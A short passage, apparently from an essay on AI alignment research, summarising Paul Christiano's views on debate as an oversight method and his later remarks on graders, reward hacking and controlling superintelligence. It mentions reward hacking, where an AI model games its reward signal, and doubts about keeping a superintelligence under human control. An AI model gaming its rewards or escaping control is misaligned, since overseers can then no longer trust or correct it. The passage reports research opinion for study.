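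How much a failure would matter also depends on the alternatives. In his 2022 reply to Bowman, Christiano allowed that another method might prove easier, so he might have given up on debate for these questions without ruling out that people could be helped to answer them. He doesn't seem to have found an easier method since for the hardest version of the problem. In *Paul Christiano*, a summary of a November 2026 interview, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help with the next few generations of models. But Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and he hopes that AI systems will find a solution themselves.
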